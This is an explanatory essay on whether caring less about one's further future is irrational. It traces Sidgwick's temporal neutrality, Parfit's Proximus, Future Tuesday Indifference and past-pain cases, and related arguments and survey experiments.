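# Is It Irrational to Care Less About Your Further Future? Sidgwick, Parfit and Future Tuesday Indifference

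## Why did Sidgwick think we should care equally about every part of our lives?

Bias toward the near means caring less about a future pleasure or pain simply because it is further in the future. Suppose a dentist can fill a patient's bad tooth this afternoon, which will hurt a little for ten minutes, or in the spring, when it will hurt badly for an hour. The patient knows this and has no doubt that she will be alive in the spring, but she still chooses to wait because spring is a long way off. Philosophers disagree about whether she has reasoned badly or has only shown what she cares about.

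Those who think she has reasoned badly usually hold temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good or bad event in one's life is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, finds this view as early as Plato's *Protagoras*, which offers an "art of measurement" as the remedy for discounting the distant future. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), a moral philosopher at Cambridge, gave the best-known modern statement of it. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), of Oxford, tested it hardest, above all in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

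People rarely prefer something only because it is nearer. Somebody who takes one cookie now over two tomorrow may also suspect that tomorrow's cookies will be stale or will never arrive. Greene argues in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that these extra motives make no difference to the dispute. If nearness is a bad reason, it is still a bad reason when combined with others, just as a liking for the fish-and-chip shop most likely to cause food poisoning is no more sensible because the shop is also cheap. The dispute also concerns enjoyment and suffering, not money, which anyone may sensibly want early because it earns interest.

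### Bias without inconsistency

One might instead think the patient's fault is a failure to stick to plans. Suppose someone can have either a reward worth 60 units of enjoyment at month 2 or one worth 100 at month 3, and she divides the value of anything by one plus the number of months she must wait for it. At month 0, the smaller reward is worth 60/3 = 20 to her and the larger 100/4 = 25, so she plans to wait for the larger. At month 2, the smaller is worth its full 60 and the larger 100/2 = 50, so she takes the smaller, though she has learned nothing new. This switch from preferring the larger, later reward to preferring the smaller, sooner one as they get closer is called a preference reversal.

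A second person halves the value of a reward for each month of delay. At month 0 she values the two rewards at 15 and 12.5, and at month 2 she values them at 60 and 50.

| Seen from | First person: 60 now worth / 100 now worth | Second person: 60 now worth / 100 now worth |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 20 / 25 | 15 / 12.5 |
| Month 1 | 30 / 33.3 | 30 / 25 |
| Month 2 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 50 |

The first person switches halfway through the second month, when both rewards are worth 40. The second never switches, because for her the smaller reward is always worth a fifth more than the larger.

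They differ in their discount rate, the rate at which concern for an event falls as the event lies further ahead. The second person's rate is constant, so each extra month of delay halves their concern. The first person's concern falls by half when the delay goes from nothing to one month, but by only a quarter when it goes from two months to three. Most people are probably more like her. In *Rationality and Time*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in November 1983, Parfit describes resolving to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time and then going back on it when the moment comes. He quotes David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wrote of the same weakness that, as the time approaches, "a new inclination to the present good springs up".

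Many economists object only to preference reversals. They allow a person to discount the future at any constant rate, however steep. *Against Time Bias* (Greene and Sullivan 2015) reports that philosophers have mostly objected to the bias itself, an objection Greene and Sullivan share. A few writers, including the philosopher Craig Callender, object to neither. Greene finds the economists' position the hardest to defend. If two people may rationally discount at different rates, why must one person keep the same rate from one month to the next? A constant rate also doesn't prevent laziness. Someone with consistent preferences may never set an alarm to exercise in the morning, and she gets no more exercise than someone who sets one and then ignores it.

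The second person in the table has never had the 100, but she has kept every resolution she ever made, so if something is wrong with her, it isn't inconsistency.

### Sidgwick's principle

Sidgwick took up the question in response to the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who had listed the features that determine the value of a pleasure: intensity, duration, certainty, and "propinquity", or nearness in time. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis tried to explain the last item by suggesting that Bentham was only reminding his readers that nearer pleasures tend to be more certain, but Parfit points out that Bentham had already listed certainty. Sidgwick discussed the list in a footnote to *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, seventh edition; first published 1874). He kept intensity and duration, treated certainty as a matter of calculating chances, and thought it reasonable to disregard nearness except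 where it reduces uncertainty. If he could forecast them equally surely, he wrote, his feelings a year ahead should be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute".

Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, remarks that Sidgwick rejects Bentham's item without argument. This is true of the footnote, but Sidgwick offers what support he has some 250 pages later, in a chapter where he looks for moral principles that are both self-evident and informative. Most candidates fail one of these tests. For example, "One ought to aim at one's own good" is self-evident, but it is uninformative if "good" just means what one ought to aim at.

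Adding the words "on the whole" gives the maxim content. Sidgwick calls one's good on the whole a mathematical whole, a quantity whose parts are the goods of particular moments. As parts, these goods are alike, so an hour of contentment does not make up more of the total because it comes first. From this he draws the principle that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now."

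Sidgwick offered no proof and thought none was needed. He wrote that, on reflection, the wrongness of preferring a lesser present good to a greater future one was as evident to him as the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes. He was selective about which principles he considered self-evident. He thought "I ought to keep my promises", for example, needed justification, however true it might be.

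Sidgwick's argument relies heavily on picturing a life as a sum, but this picture supports less than he wanted. If a life is a sum, an hour next year adds as much to the total as an equally good hour today. Concluding that a person must care only about the total takes a further step. Someone biased toward the near can agree that the two hours add equally to the total and still care about how soon each one comes.

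Sidgwick allowed that a person may prefer a present good because it is more certain. If she can have 40 units of enjoyment now for sure, or a 30 per cent chance of 100 in ten years, the later prospect is worth only 30 to her, and she may reasonably take the 40. She may also give more weight to a week ten years from now than to this week, if by then she will have greater means or capacity for happiness. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, calls both of these applications of neutrality, since in each case timing matters only through its link to something else. He adds a case that Sidgwick did not foresee, in which a life that climbs from misfortune to success may be better than one with the same ingredients in the opposite order. Somebody who believes this can choose to have her pleasures later and still be neutral, because she is choosing the better life. The principle also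 does not depend on Sidgwick's belief that pleasure is the only ultimate good. It could apply equally to knowledge or achievement, provided that the good comes in amounts spread over a lifetime.

Hume held the opposite view. He called his own bias toward the near an infirmity that he might regret, but he denied that it is contrary to reason "to prefer even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". He thought a person could wish to be rid of such a preference without being mistaken to have it.

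John Rawls, a leading twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, agreed with Sidgwick. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, quotes Rawls as holding that mere location in time "is not in itself a rational ground" for more or less regard. But Scheffler doubts that Sidgwick was entitled to present the principle as common sense, since most people have robust preferences that conflict with it. The patient who puts off the dentist is weak evidence for this doubt, because Sidgwick's claim was about what people call rational as opposed to impulsive, and she may well call herself impulsive. Preferences that people stand by on reflection are a more serious problem for Sidgwick, and relief that a pain is already past seems to be one.

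### "Who?" and "when?"

A reader who does not find the principle self-evident will want a reason for it. Parfit thought much the best reason was that a pain will not be any less painful, when it comes, because it is further off. Skelton thinks Sidgwick should give much the same reason. If pleasantness alone makes a pleasure valuable, coming sooner cannot make it more valuable.

To test the argument, Parfit invents a man called Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly, and has no wish to be different. Offered an hour of pain today or ten hours next year, he might well choose the ten hours. Parfit uses the name "Self-interest Theory" for the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself over his whole life. An egoist who accepts this theory must condemn Proximus, who knowingly does what is worse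 for himself.

The egoist begins with the obvious rule that you should never choose what you know to be worse. Proximus accepts this rule for pains that differ only in how bad they are, but his two pains also differ in when they come, and he gives weight to that too. The egoist then makes the good argument that a difference in timing is not a difference in painfulness. But the egoist himself gives weight to whose pain it is. He will let a stranger suffer a great deal to spare himself a little, even though a pain is no less painful for being someone else's. If that is allowed, Proximus may also give weight to when a pain comes.

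An egoist might reply that a pain next year will hurt *me* just as much as a pain today, whereas a stranger's pain won't hurt me at all. Parfit separates this into two claims. The first is that delay does not make a pain less painful, which is true, but neither does a change of sufferer. The second is that delay does not make the pain any less mine. This is also true, but it only means that time and personal identity are different things. Neither claim shows what the egoist needed to show, which is that it matters who suffers but not when.

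A strict utilitarian can still use the argument from painfulness despite Parfit's reply, because he gives everyone's pain equal weight. But nearly everyone thinks it reasonable to mind their own toothache more than a stranger's, and the argument is useless to them. Parfit's reply removes the best reason for calling Proximus irrational, but it does not establish that he is rational.

Sidgwick had seen the difficulty a century earlier. He built the good of the universe out of the goods of individuals in the same way that he built the good of a life out of the goods of its moments. Some egoists accepted this reasoning about a life but resisted it about the universe. Sidgwick replied that if they may ask the utilitarian why they should give up their own happiness for someone else's, it must be fair to ask them, "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" He thought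 the question especially awkward for followers of Hume, who regard the self as only a connected series of feelings, because they would have to explain why one part of the series should be concerned with another part any more than with a different series. He then dropped the question because common sense does not ask for reasons to pursue one's own interest.

Near the end of the book, Sidgwick answered that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Brink develops this into a defence of the egoist based on compensation. When the patient puts up with the dentist today, she is compensated because she later enjoys a sound tooth. When she suffers for a stranger's benefit, nobody compensates her unless the stranger chooses to. This is a real difference between "who?" and "when?", of the kind Parfit had asked for.

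One could object that the patient as she is this afternoon gets nothing in return, since only the patient as she is next spring benefits. Brink replies that a momentary slice of a person does not last long enough to act or to receive anything, and that longer segments overlap in indefinitely many ways, so no particular segment can claim to be the one that loses out. He thinks it is more natural to count gains and losses for the whole person. That seems right if a person's identity over time is as solid as Sidgwick supposed, which Parfit came to deny. But Proximus can agree that he himself will receive the benefit and still reply that he will receive it late, and that he cares less about what comes late. Brink has explained why a sacrifice for one's own future differs from a sacrifice for a stranger, but he has not yet shown that the later benefit must count at its full value now.

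### Sullivan's Life-Saving Argument

Meghan Sullivan's book *Time Biases* (2018) contains an attempt to convict Proximus without saying anything about painfulness. She calls it the Life-Saving Argument, and Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, sets out its steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A rational person prefers, at every moment, that the rest of her life go as well as it can. Sullivan calls this the Success Principle.
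2. Someone biased toward the near, faced with a smaller good now and a greater one much later, prefers and takes the smaller.
3. The rest of her life would go better if she preferred and took the greater.
4. So her bias is irrational, at least where she faces trades of this kind.

The second premise needs a qualification, because a slight bias won't lead someone to choose the smaller good in every trade. Someone who discounts a good by only a tenth for each month of delay will wait from month 2 to month 3 for the 100, which she values at 90, rather than take the 60 in month 2. But if she is offered 62 instead of the 100, she values it at 55.8 and takes the 60. Sullivan's argument requires only that a biased person choose the smaller good in some trade, and any steady bias, however slight, will lead a person to do that.

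Proximus could hardly reject the third premise by saying that a life goes better when its goods come soon. Parfit himself says that, on every plausible theory of what is in a person's interests, we should discount for uncertainty but not for mere remoteness. Proximus would have to claim that his life goes better with the 60, and by next year he would find that hard to maintain.

That leaves the Success Principle. Two objections in Parfit's paper bear on it. Parfit was answering an egoist who complained that bias toward the near is bad for us. His first objection was that an attitude can be bad for us without being irrational, as grief can be. Told that his sorrow was fruitless, Hume answered, "Very true, and for that very reason I am sorry." This objection does little damage to Sullivan's argument. A grieving man does not prefer to be unhappy; he is unhappy because he loves someone. Proximus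 knowingly prefers the worse course for his life when he takes the smaller good, and Sullivan criticises that preference, not its side effects.

The other objection is more serious. The third premise is true only if we read the Success Principle as assuming that what matters is whether something is bad for us, with every part of the future counted equally. Proximus denies exactly this. He wants his life to go well, and he wants it more for the near part than for the far part. Timmerman likewise objects that a closely related principle, that it is always irrational to prefer less good on balance for oneself, would beg the question as a premise against time bias. Campbell (2019), in a review also titled *Time Biases*, notes that because Sullivan speaks only of life "going forward", she may avoid begging the question against people who care less about the past. That concession does not help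 Proximus, who disagrees about how to weigh one part of the future against another.

Parfit's charge still applies to the Life-Saving Argument if the argument is meant to persuade Proximus from premises he already accepts. The argument does show that, to defend himself, Proximus must say he can rationally prefer a life he himself considers worse, because its good parts come sooner. Hume would have allowed this defence. Greene replies that if we are ever to criticise what people prefer, and not just whether their preferences are consistent, we should start here. The criticism then has to rest on the claim that distance from the present is an arbitrary thing to care about, which Sullivan defends in a separate argument. The usual test of that claim is another of Parfit's inventions, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday.

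## What does the man who ignores future Tuesdays show?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his experiences will be. He cares equally about all the parts of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will come on a future Tuesday. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference. If the man must choose between a painful operation next Tuesday and a much milder one next Wednesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

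The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who feels it. He doesn't think there is anything special about Tuesdays, which he knows to be part of a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that might justify his attitude, and simply doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

### A preference with no mistake behind it

Parfit aimed the case at a view he traces to Hume. On this view, reasoning deals only with beliefs, which can be true or false. A desire cannot be false, so it is irrational only if it rests on a false belief or some other error in reasoning. The Tuesday man has made no such error, so a follower of Hume must say that his indifference is not irrational.

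Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A person's reason for reading a book is seldom just that she wants to, and is more often something about the book, such as its wit. A desire can therefore be irrational even if the person has no false beliefs, if what she wants is in no way worth wanting. By "irrational" Parfit means only "open to rational criticism", which he thinks is a matter of degree.

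He lets a lot through. Some people love cold showers and some can't bear the squeak of chalk, and neither attitude can be irrational, because it is part of what makes the experience pleasant or unpleasant for them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had imagined someone with a whim that there should be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls it an excellent whim. He even allows that a person may prefer the worse of two pains if she wants to do penance, or to toughen herself, or thinks that suffering will make her wise. The Tuesday man has no reason of this sort, and the argument against him is short:

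1. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
2. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
3. That a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
4. So his preference is irrational.

Philosophers call this an arbitrariness objection: it holds that a preference is irrational because it depends on a difference that is no reason for it. The second premise is true because Parfit made the man that way. A Humean will reject the third, which Parfit doesn't derive from anything more basic. The Humean can say that the day of the week does give this man a reason, because he cares about it. About the only reply is that, if so, anything could be a reason for somebody. Parfit himself concludes that if no desire is irrational, and it is rational to do whatever best fulfils one's present desires, then "it could be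 rational to do anything".

### The next year and the nearest mile

One might object that nobody is like this, and that we shouldn't trust our judgement about someone so bizarre. Parfit answers by describing people who are a little more like us.

One of them has a bias toward the next year. He cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. His only reason for discounting the longer pain is that it is more than a year away. Parfit finds it hard to see how someone could have reason to care only half as much about a pain because it comes after 53 weeks instead of 52.

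A woman whose concern for a pain falls by 1.3 per cent with each week of delay would also care roughly half as much about a pain a year away. But she would care almost as much about a pain in week 53 as about one in week 52, and given the same choice she would take the two weeks of pain. Her attitude is closer to the ordinary bias toward the near, because a small difference in timing makes a small difference to her concern. She therefore doesn't have to justify a large drop at any single week.

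Parfit also describes a man with Within-a-Mile Altruism. If a fire or flood strikes people less than a mile from his home, he gives generously, but he won't help people a mile and a quarter away. He cares much less about people beyond the mile, and isn't just using it to limit what he spends on charity. Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational, though he doesn't call it irrational to care more about your own community than about strangers, as many people do.

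Parfit makes two complaints about all three men. Their concern is "purely positional", depending on where or when a pain occurs and not on what it is like, and it draws an arbitrary line. Only the first complaint applies to the ordinary bias, so he stops short of condemning it here. He says it is "perhaps defensible" to think that a pain's being further off is a reason to care less about it now, and he leaves the question to a later chapter.

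Parfit's main opponent in this part of the book is the Self-interest Theory. The rival he favours says, roughly, that we have most reason to do what would best fulfil our present desires, so long as those desires are not irrational. To defend this rival he needs some desires to be irrational, and the man who ignores future Tuesdays gives him an example. He doesn't need the bias toward the near to be irrational too, so he could leave that question for later. As he points out, his theory could include a requirement to care equally about all the parts of one's life, provided this need not be one's dominant concern.

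If the Tuesday man's concern faded gradually through Monday, reached its lowest point at noon on Tuesday, and recovered by Wednesday night, he would no longer be drawing an arbitrary line, but he would seem hardly more sensible. His main fault must therefore be that he cares about the day of the week at all. If distance from the present were equally unworthy of concern, a gradual bias toward the near would be no better than an abrupt one. But the example doesn't establish that it is. Someone may think that nearness matters and Tuesdays don't, and an argument against her has to be about nearness.

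The comparison with altruism suggests a possible defense for someone biased toward the near. A person who cares most about her own community usually does so because its members' lives are connected with hers, and they mostly happen to live nearby. The physical distance itself doesn't usually matter to her. Bias toward the near would be easier to defend if distance in time also brought with it some difference of this kind. Otherwise, someone with this bias has to say, as Proximus does, that distance matters in itself.

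### Is the fault that he changes his mind?

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person values, and she argues that the man is much less obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes two ways Street fills in the details.

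In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is content to have agony scheduled for the next day, but when Tuesday begins he is appalled and tries to get out of it. Street describes the different stages of this man as at war with one another. Chappell says it is almost as if a new person took over the body every Tuesday. If so, we may be objecting to how unfairly the man treats the Tuesday person during the rest of the week, rather than to a failure of reason.

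In the other version the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history, his attitude to pain changes in a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he regards it with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. If we picture him this way, it seems quite sensible for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

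Chappell agrees that this would be sensible but denies that Indy is indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. He wants to avoid suffering, like most people, and Tuesday happens to be the day when pain doesn't make him suffer.

Chappell thinks a fair test needs a man whose mind works the same way all week and whose indifference depends on the idea of Tuesday. If this man wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as ever. He must choose between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience. One gives him intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary after someone has brainwashed him into thinking it is Wednesday, and the other gives him moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent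 to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering, but if Indy does so, he no longer looks reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

Street could let Indy choose the moderate suffering. He would then no longer be an example of real Future Tuesday Indifference, but she could still say that the only Tuesday man we find easy to understand differs slightly from the one Parfit described. If a man chose the intense suffering, she could say that he will suffer only because someone has deceived him about the date. This is a weak defence, since the deception doesn't make the suffering any milder. She would do better to say that he is acting on what he values, and that we are dismayed because we value something else.

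That defence covers many people, some of them much worse than the Tuesday man. Street's subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics", and a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) discusses another of them, an ideal Caligula. Suppose this emperor wants above all to make other people suffer and is perfectly consistent about it. If his reasons depend only on what he values, he has no reason to stop. Someone who accepts this conclusion about Caligula will easily accept the same about a man who ignores Tuesdays, but most people will find the conclusion about Caligula very hard to accept.

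The man in *Reasons and Persons* differs slightly from both Indy and Chappell's man. On Tuesdays, Parfit writes, "he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him", so his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he prefers the mild pain, though he has learned only that the day has come. Someone who objects only to changes of this kind could condemn him without having any view about whether Tuesdays matter. If that were the only objection to him, the example would provide no argument against a person who discounts at a constant rate, since she never changes her mind in this way.

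The man with a bias toward the next year also changes his mind. After five or six weeks his longer ordeal comes within the year, so he counts it in full and wishes he had chosen the shorter one. But the man with Within-a-Mile Altruism need never change his mind, and he still seems irrational. So does Chappell's man, who has the same attitude to Tuesdays all week. An arbitrary preference therefore seems to be irrational in some cases even when it is stable, and the preference of Parfit's Tuesday man seems both arbitrary and unstable.

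### Not caring about agony at all

Parfit returned to the man who ignores future Tuesdays in *On What Matters* (2011), where he attacked theories on which all our reasons for acting come from our desires or aims. Parfit (2001) had already called these theories "desire-based" and contrasted them with value-based theories, on which reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving.

One argument in the 2011 book concerns someone who is indifferent to future agony on every day, not just Tuesdays. As T. R. Edward sets it out, the argument has two premises: this person has a reason to avoid future agony, and subjectivism, the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires, implies that he has none. The conclusion is that subjectivism is false.

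A subjectivist could deny that he has a reason to avoid the agony, much as Street might. Or the subjectivist could say that his reasons now depend partly on his future desires, including his strong desire for the agony to stop once it comes. This second answer sounds more humane, but she would have to give up the claim that only present desires count. She would then have to say whether a desire he will have in ten years counts for less than one he will have tomorrow, which is the original question about discounting in another form.

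Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it does not apply to most people who are biased toward the near. Proximus cares about next year's agony, but less than about today's. To show that he is irrational, Parfit would need the stronger premise that agony next year gives us just as much reason for concern now as equal agony today. Proximus rejects that premise, which is very nearly Sidgwick's principle.

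### Testing people's actual preferences

Many philosophers go further than Parfit did in 1984 and say that nearness is arbitrary in much the same way as falling on a Tuesday. In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) looked for an objection that does not assume that timing is always irrelevant. If how strongly people favour the near depends on some other feature of an event that plainly shouldn't make a difference, their preferences would be arbitrary whether or not timing itself matters. Latham, Miller and colleagues looked for such a feature that affects both this bias and the preference for having one's pains in the past.

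Latham and colleagues ran two online experiments with people in the United States. Participants imagined that three months ago they had taken a pill that saved them from a fatal disease. Its one side effect is three days of intense pain at some time in the year after they took it. Other participants read the same story with pleasure, a happy mood or a sad mood in place of the pain. In the second experiment, the side effect was a very pleasant or unpleasant taste, smell, feeling on the skin or visual effect. Participants then said whether they would rather learn that the three days would begin tomorrow or in five months, or whether they had no preference.

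The first experiment began with 583 people and the second with 1,171. After dropping everyone who failed the attention and comprehension checks, Latham and colleagues had 241 and 503 left. They found no sign that the kind of experience affected whether people wanted it sooner or later. Whether it was pleasant or unpleasant had a clear effect in both experiments, but the opposite of what they had predicted. They had expected more bias toward the near for unpleasant experiences than for pleasant ones, but people who read about something unpleasant more often wanted it tomorrow than in five months.

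People who wanted to get pain over with therefore outnumbered people like the patient who puts off the dentist. This may not be true of people in general, because more than half of the participants were excluded and online workers are not typical of the population. But the result is some reason not to assume that most people put off pain whenever they can.

Latham and colleagues find it intuitive that whether an experience is good or bad should not affect how much its timing matters, and they think an arbitrariness objection could be built on this. The objection would be limited, because someone could meet it by discounting her pains and pleasures at exactly the same rate. That would remove the fault the experiments found but leave her as biased toward the near as before.

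The experiments may also not have measured attitudes to time, because people can want a pain or pleasure sooner without caring about timing for its own sake. Latham and colleagues suggest that people want pain early because waiting for it is unpleasant. If three days of pain in five months also mean five months of dread, a temporally neutral person would want the pain tomorrow, because she would suffer less in total. Looking forward to a pleasure is enjoyable, but it can also make the present seem dull by comparison, which gives people a motive to have the pleasure sooner.

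An experimenter might try to remove the dread by telling participants to imagine feeling none, but Latham and colleagues doubt that anyone can form a preference about a future pain without anticipating it at least a little. They also report that Callender is not sure that it even makes sense to suppose that people care about distance in time itself, because it goes along with ageing, changes in memory and many other kinds of physical change.

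If Callender is right, Greene's point that a bad reason stays bad when it is mixed with others helps less than it seemed, because it matters only if nearness is among people's reasons. It would then be hard to name any real person to whom the arbitrariness objection applies. Still, Callender's doubt seems too strong if it is about what we can imagine. We can tell Proximus that the pain, the dread and the risk will be the same whether he suffers this year or next, and if he still says "next year", we understand his answer.

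## Can we condemn bias toward the near but accept relief that pain is past?

People who choose to get a pain over with may still care less about distant pains. Parfit explains their choice by the bias toward the future, a preference for one's pains to be past and one's pleasures to be still to come. Having a pain early puts it in the past sooner, and saving a pleasure keeps it in the future. Parfit remembered deciding on his tenth birthday that he would always eat the marzipan last.

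Hardly anyone apologises for this second bias. Relief that a pain is over seems sensible, but anyone who condemns Proximus on the ground that timing never matters would have to condemn that relief too.

### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

In "My Past or Future Operations", Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he is to have a completely safe but very painful operation that requires him to stay conscious. Afterwards, the staff give each patient a drug that erases the memory of the last few hours. He asks the nurse whether he has had his operation yet. She knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which of them he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check, he hopes that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday.

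The amnesia is there to make the comparison fair. Someone who is about to suffer has no memory of the pain, only a belief that it is coming and some ability to imagine it. The drug puts the patient in the same position toward a past pain, which he can believe in and imagine but not remember. Parfit also gives a version without amnesia, in which he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and is finished, or he had two hours and has one more to come today. He still hopes he had the five hours, although the alternative is only three hours in total.

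Parfit thinks most people would share these hopes and would make them come true if they could. But in the first case they are hoping for a life with nine more hours of agony. An egoist who tells Proximus that a difference in timing is not a difference in painfulness must say the same to this patient. If he accepts that the patient may care whether a pain is past or future, he needs another reason to condemn Proximus for caring whether it is near or far.

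### Does it matter that we can't change the past?

Perhaps it is reasonable to stop caring about yesterday's pain, because we can affect only future pain. Parfit replies with prisoners who know that they will be tortured later today and can't prevent it. They don't think of this as equivalent to torture that has already happened, and they will be greatly relieved when it is over.

The egoist can answer that an attitude need not fit every case. We can usually affect the future, and worrying about the past would distract us from it. Parfit points out that the same excuse applies to bias toward the near. We have less time to prevent tomorrow's pain than next year's, so paying more attention to tomorrow's is also useful.

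The two biases still differ in practice. Proximus can swap an hour of pain today for ten hours next year, but nobody can swap it for ten hours yesterday, so only the bias toward the near seems to be bad for us. Parfit replies, as he did about grief, that an attitude can be bad for us without being irrational. He also thinks the bias toward the future is bad for us in some way.

Our helplessness about the past probably explains only part of our bias toward the future. Latham and colleagues (2020), in *Future bias in action*, asked people about electric shocks and found that the bias was weaker, but did not disappear, in scenarios where participants believed they could affect the past.

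### The man who feels no relief

Parfit's temporally neutral man, whom he calls Timeless, wakes in the same hospital and learns that his operation either took ten hours yesterday or will take ten hours today. The nurse returns and tells him it was yesterday, which she thinks is good news. Timeless is just as glum as before. He says the ordeal was just as long and painful, and is just as much a part of his life.

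Most of us feel that he is missing something, but it is hard to say what. Telling him that the pain is "over and done with" only repeats that it is past.

Parfit thinks we would be happier if we were like Timeless. We would lose our relief when bad things ended, but we would no longer be sad when good things did. We could also let most of our bad memories go and dwell on the good ones, whereas it is dangerous to ignore bad things that may lie ahead. The greatest gain would be in our attitude to death. If someone like Timeless began to exist today as an adult, as Adam did, she would not be horrified that she did not exist yesterday, because she would have her whole life to look forward to. On her last day she would have her whole life to look back on, and Parfit sees no reason why not existing tomorrow should trouble her more. He allows that this would not console people whose joy in the future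 comes from making plans.

These benefits undermine the egoist's claim that only the bias toward the near is bad for us. But they don't show that relief is irrational, just as the harm grief does us doesn't show that grief is irrational.

### Time's passage and the exile's mother

Perhaps Timeless overlooks the fact that time passes. A future pain is getting closer, while a past one is only getting further away. Philosophers disagree about whether time really passes, and Parfit doesn't take sides. Some think "now" works like "here" and merely picks out the time at which someone is thinking or speaking. Others think there is an objective present that moves, like a spotlight travelling down a line of chorus girls.

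If time really does pass, the egoist can say that pains matter because of what they are like when present, instead of saying that timing never matters. Every future pain, however distant, will be present one day, but a past pain never will be again. On this view, Proximus is irrational and the patient's relief is justified, which is what most people want to say.

Parfit suspects that this argument begs the question, and he tests it with another case. An exile who knows his mother is dying hears that she faces months of terrible pain that no drug can relieve. The next day he learns that she has already suffered those months of pain and died. If past pain doesn't matter, he should feel as if she had died painlessly. Parfit is sure that in the exile's place he would be only a little less distressed, even if he also learned that she had been free of pain for her last month. Yet he is completely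 indifferent to his own past suffering, including the worst he could remember, three days in 1979. The mother's pain is as much in the past as his own, so the passage of time can't justify both reactions.

Someone might say that when the exile learns his mother's pain is over, he stops being concerned about her and feels only sympathy, which people can't feel for themselves. Parfit replies that while the exile thought her pain lay ahead, he could do nothing useful, not even send her a message. He could only feel sad, and his sadness would be much the same the next day.

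### The two positions Parfit leaves open

Parfit concludes that the egoist can hope to defend only two positions. He can insist on temporal neutrality throughout and condemn Proximus, but he must then also call it irrational to be relieved that one's own pain is over. Or he can appeal to time's passage and say that past suffering can't matter. He can then accept the patient's relief, but he must call the exile's distress irrational.

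Parfit finds both consequences hard to believe. He offers some support for the neutral position. Evolution could have given us a bias toward the future whether or not we have reason for it. If the bias is much weaker when we think about other people, that may be because we see more clearly when our own pain is not involved. But he does not endorse this defense, and he counts it as a further weakness that the egoist has to choose between the two positions. He concludes that caring less about the further future may be irrational, but that we can't be certain it is until we settle what would make it so.

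In *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), Chappell tries to make neutrality easier to accept by arguing that a neutralist need only object to biased preferences, and can accept feelings that change with time. Parfit had mentioned the excitement people feel when the lights go down in a theatre. Chappell says that nobody later regrets this excitement, but that he would regret choosing a smaller pleasure just because it came first. On this view the patient may feel relieved that his operation is over, though he would be wrong to choose the ten hours if he could. This helps with Timeless, who faces ten hours either way. It helps less with Parfit's patient, who is already hoping for the ten hours before the nurse returns, because it is hard to hope for one outcome over another without preferring it.

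### How much past pain will people accept?

Parfit relied mainly on his own reactions. For *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (2021), Greene, Latham and colleagues surveyed 522 people in the United States and kept the 302 who answered the questions and passed an attention check. Participants imagined being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage, living on bland food. One morning the astronaut can't remember which schedule the food dispenser is on. Either it has already served the astronaut's most disliked meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or it will serve that meal once, tomorrow. Other participants read about a favourite meal, or about an astronaut called Freddie rather than themselves.

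| Meal | Astronaut | Preferred ten in the past | Preferred one tomorrow | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most disliked | Oneself | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Most disliked | Freddie | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Favourite | Oneself | 65.7% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Favourite | Freddie | 64.9% | 16.2% | 18.9% |

Most people would accept ten bad meals in the past to avoid one tomorrow, as Parfit would have predicted. But they would not give up ten good meals in the past for one still to come, so they don't treat past pleasures as worthless. A bad meal is much milder than ten hours of surgery, though, and the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues, in *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, mention recent studies in which adults and children dropped the usual preference for past pain and future pleasure when there was more pain or pleasure in the past than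 in the future.

The answers about Freddie are a problem for anyone who thinks we don't care whether other people's pain is past or future. But they don't settle the case of the exile, because Freddie is alive and presumably glad that his bad meals are behind him. Parfit said that he too would be less distressed if his mother were still alive and now free of pain, since he would take her attitude into account.

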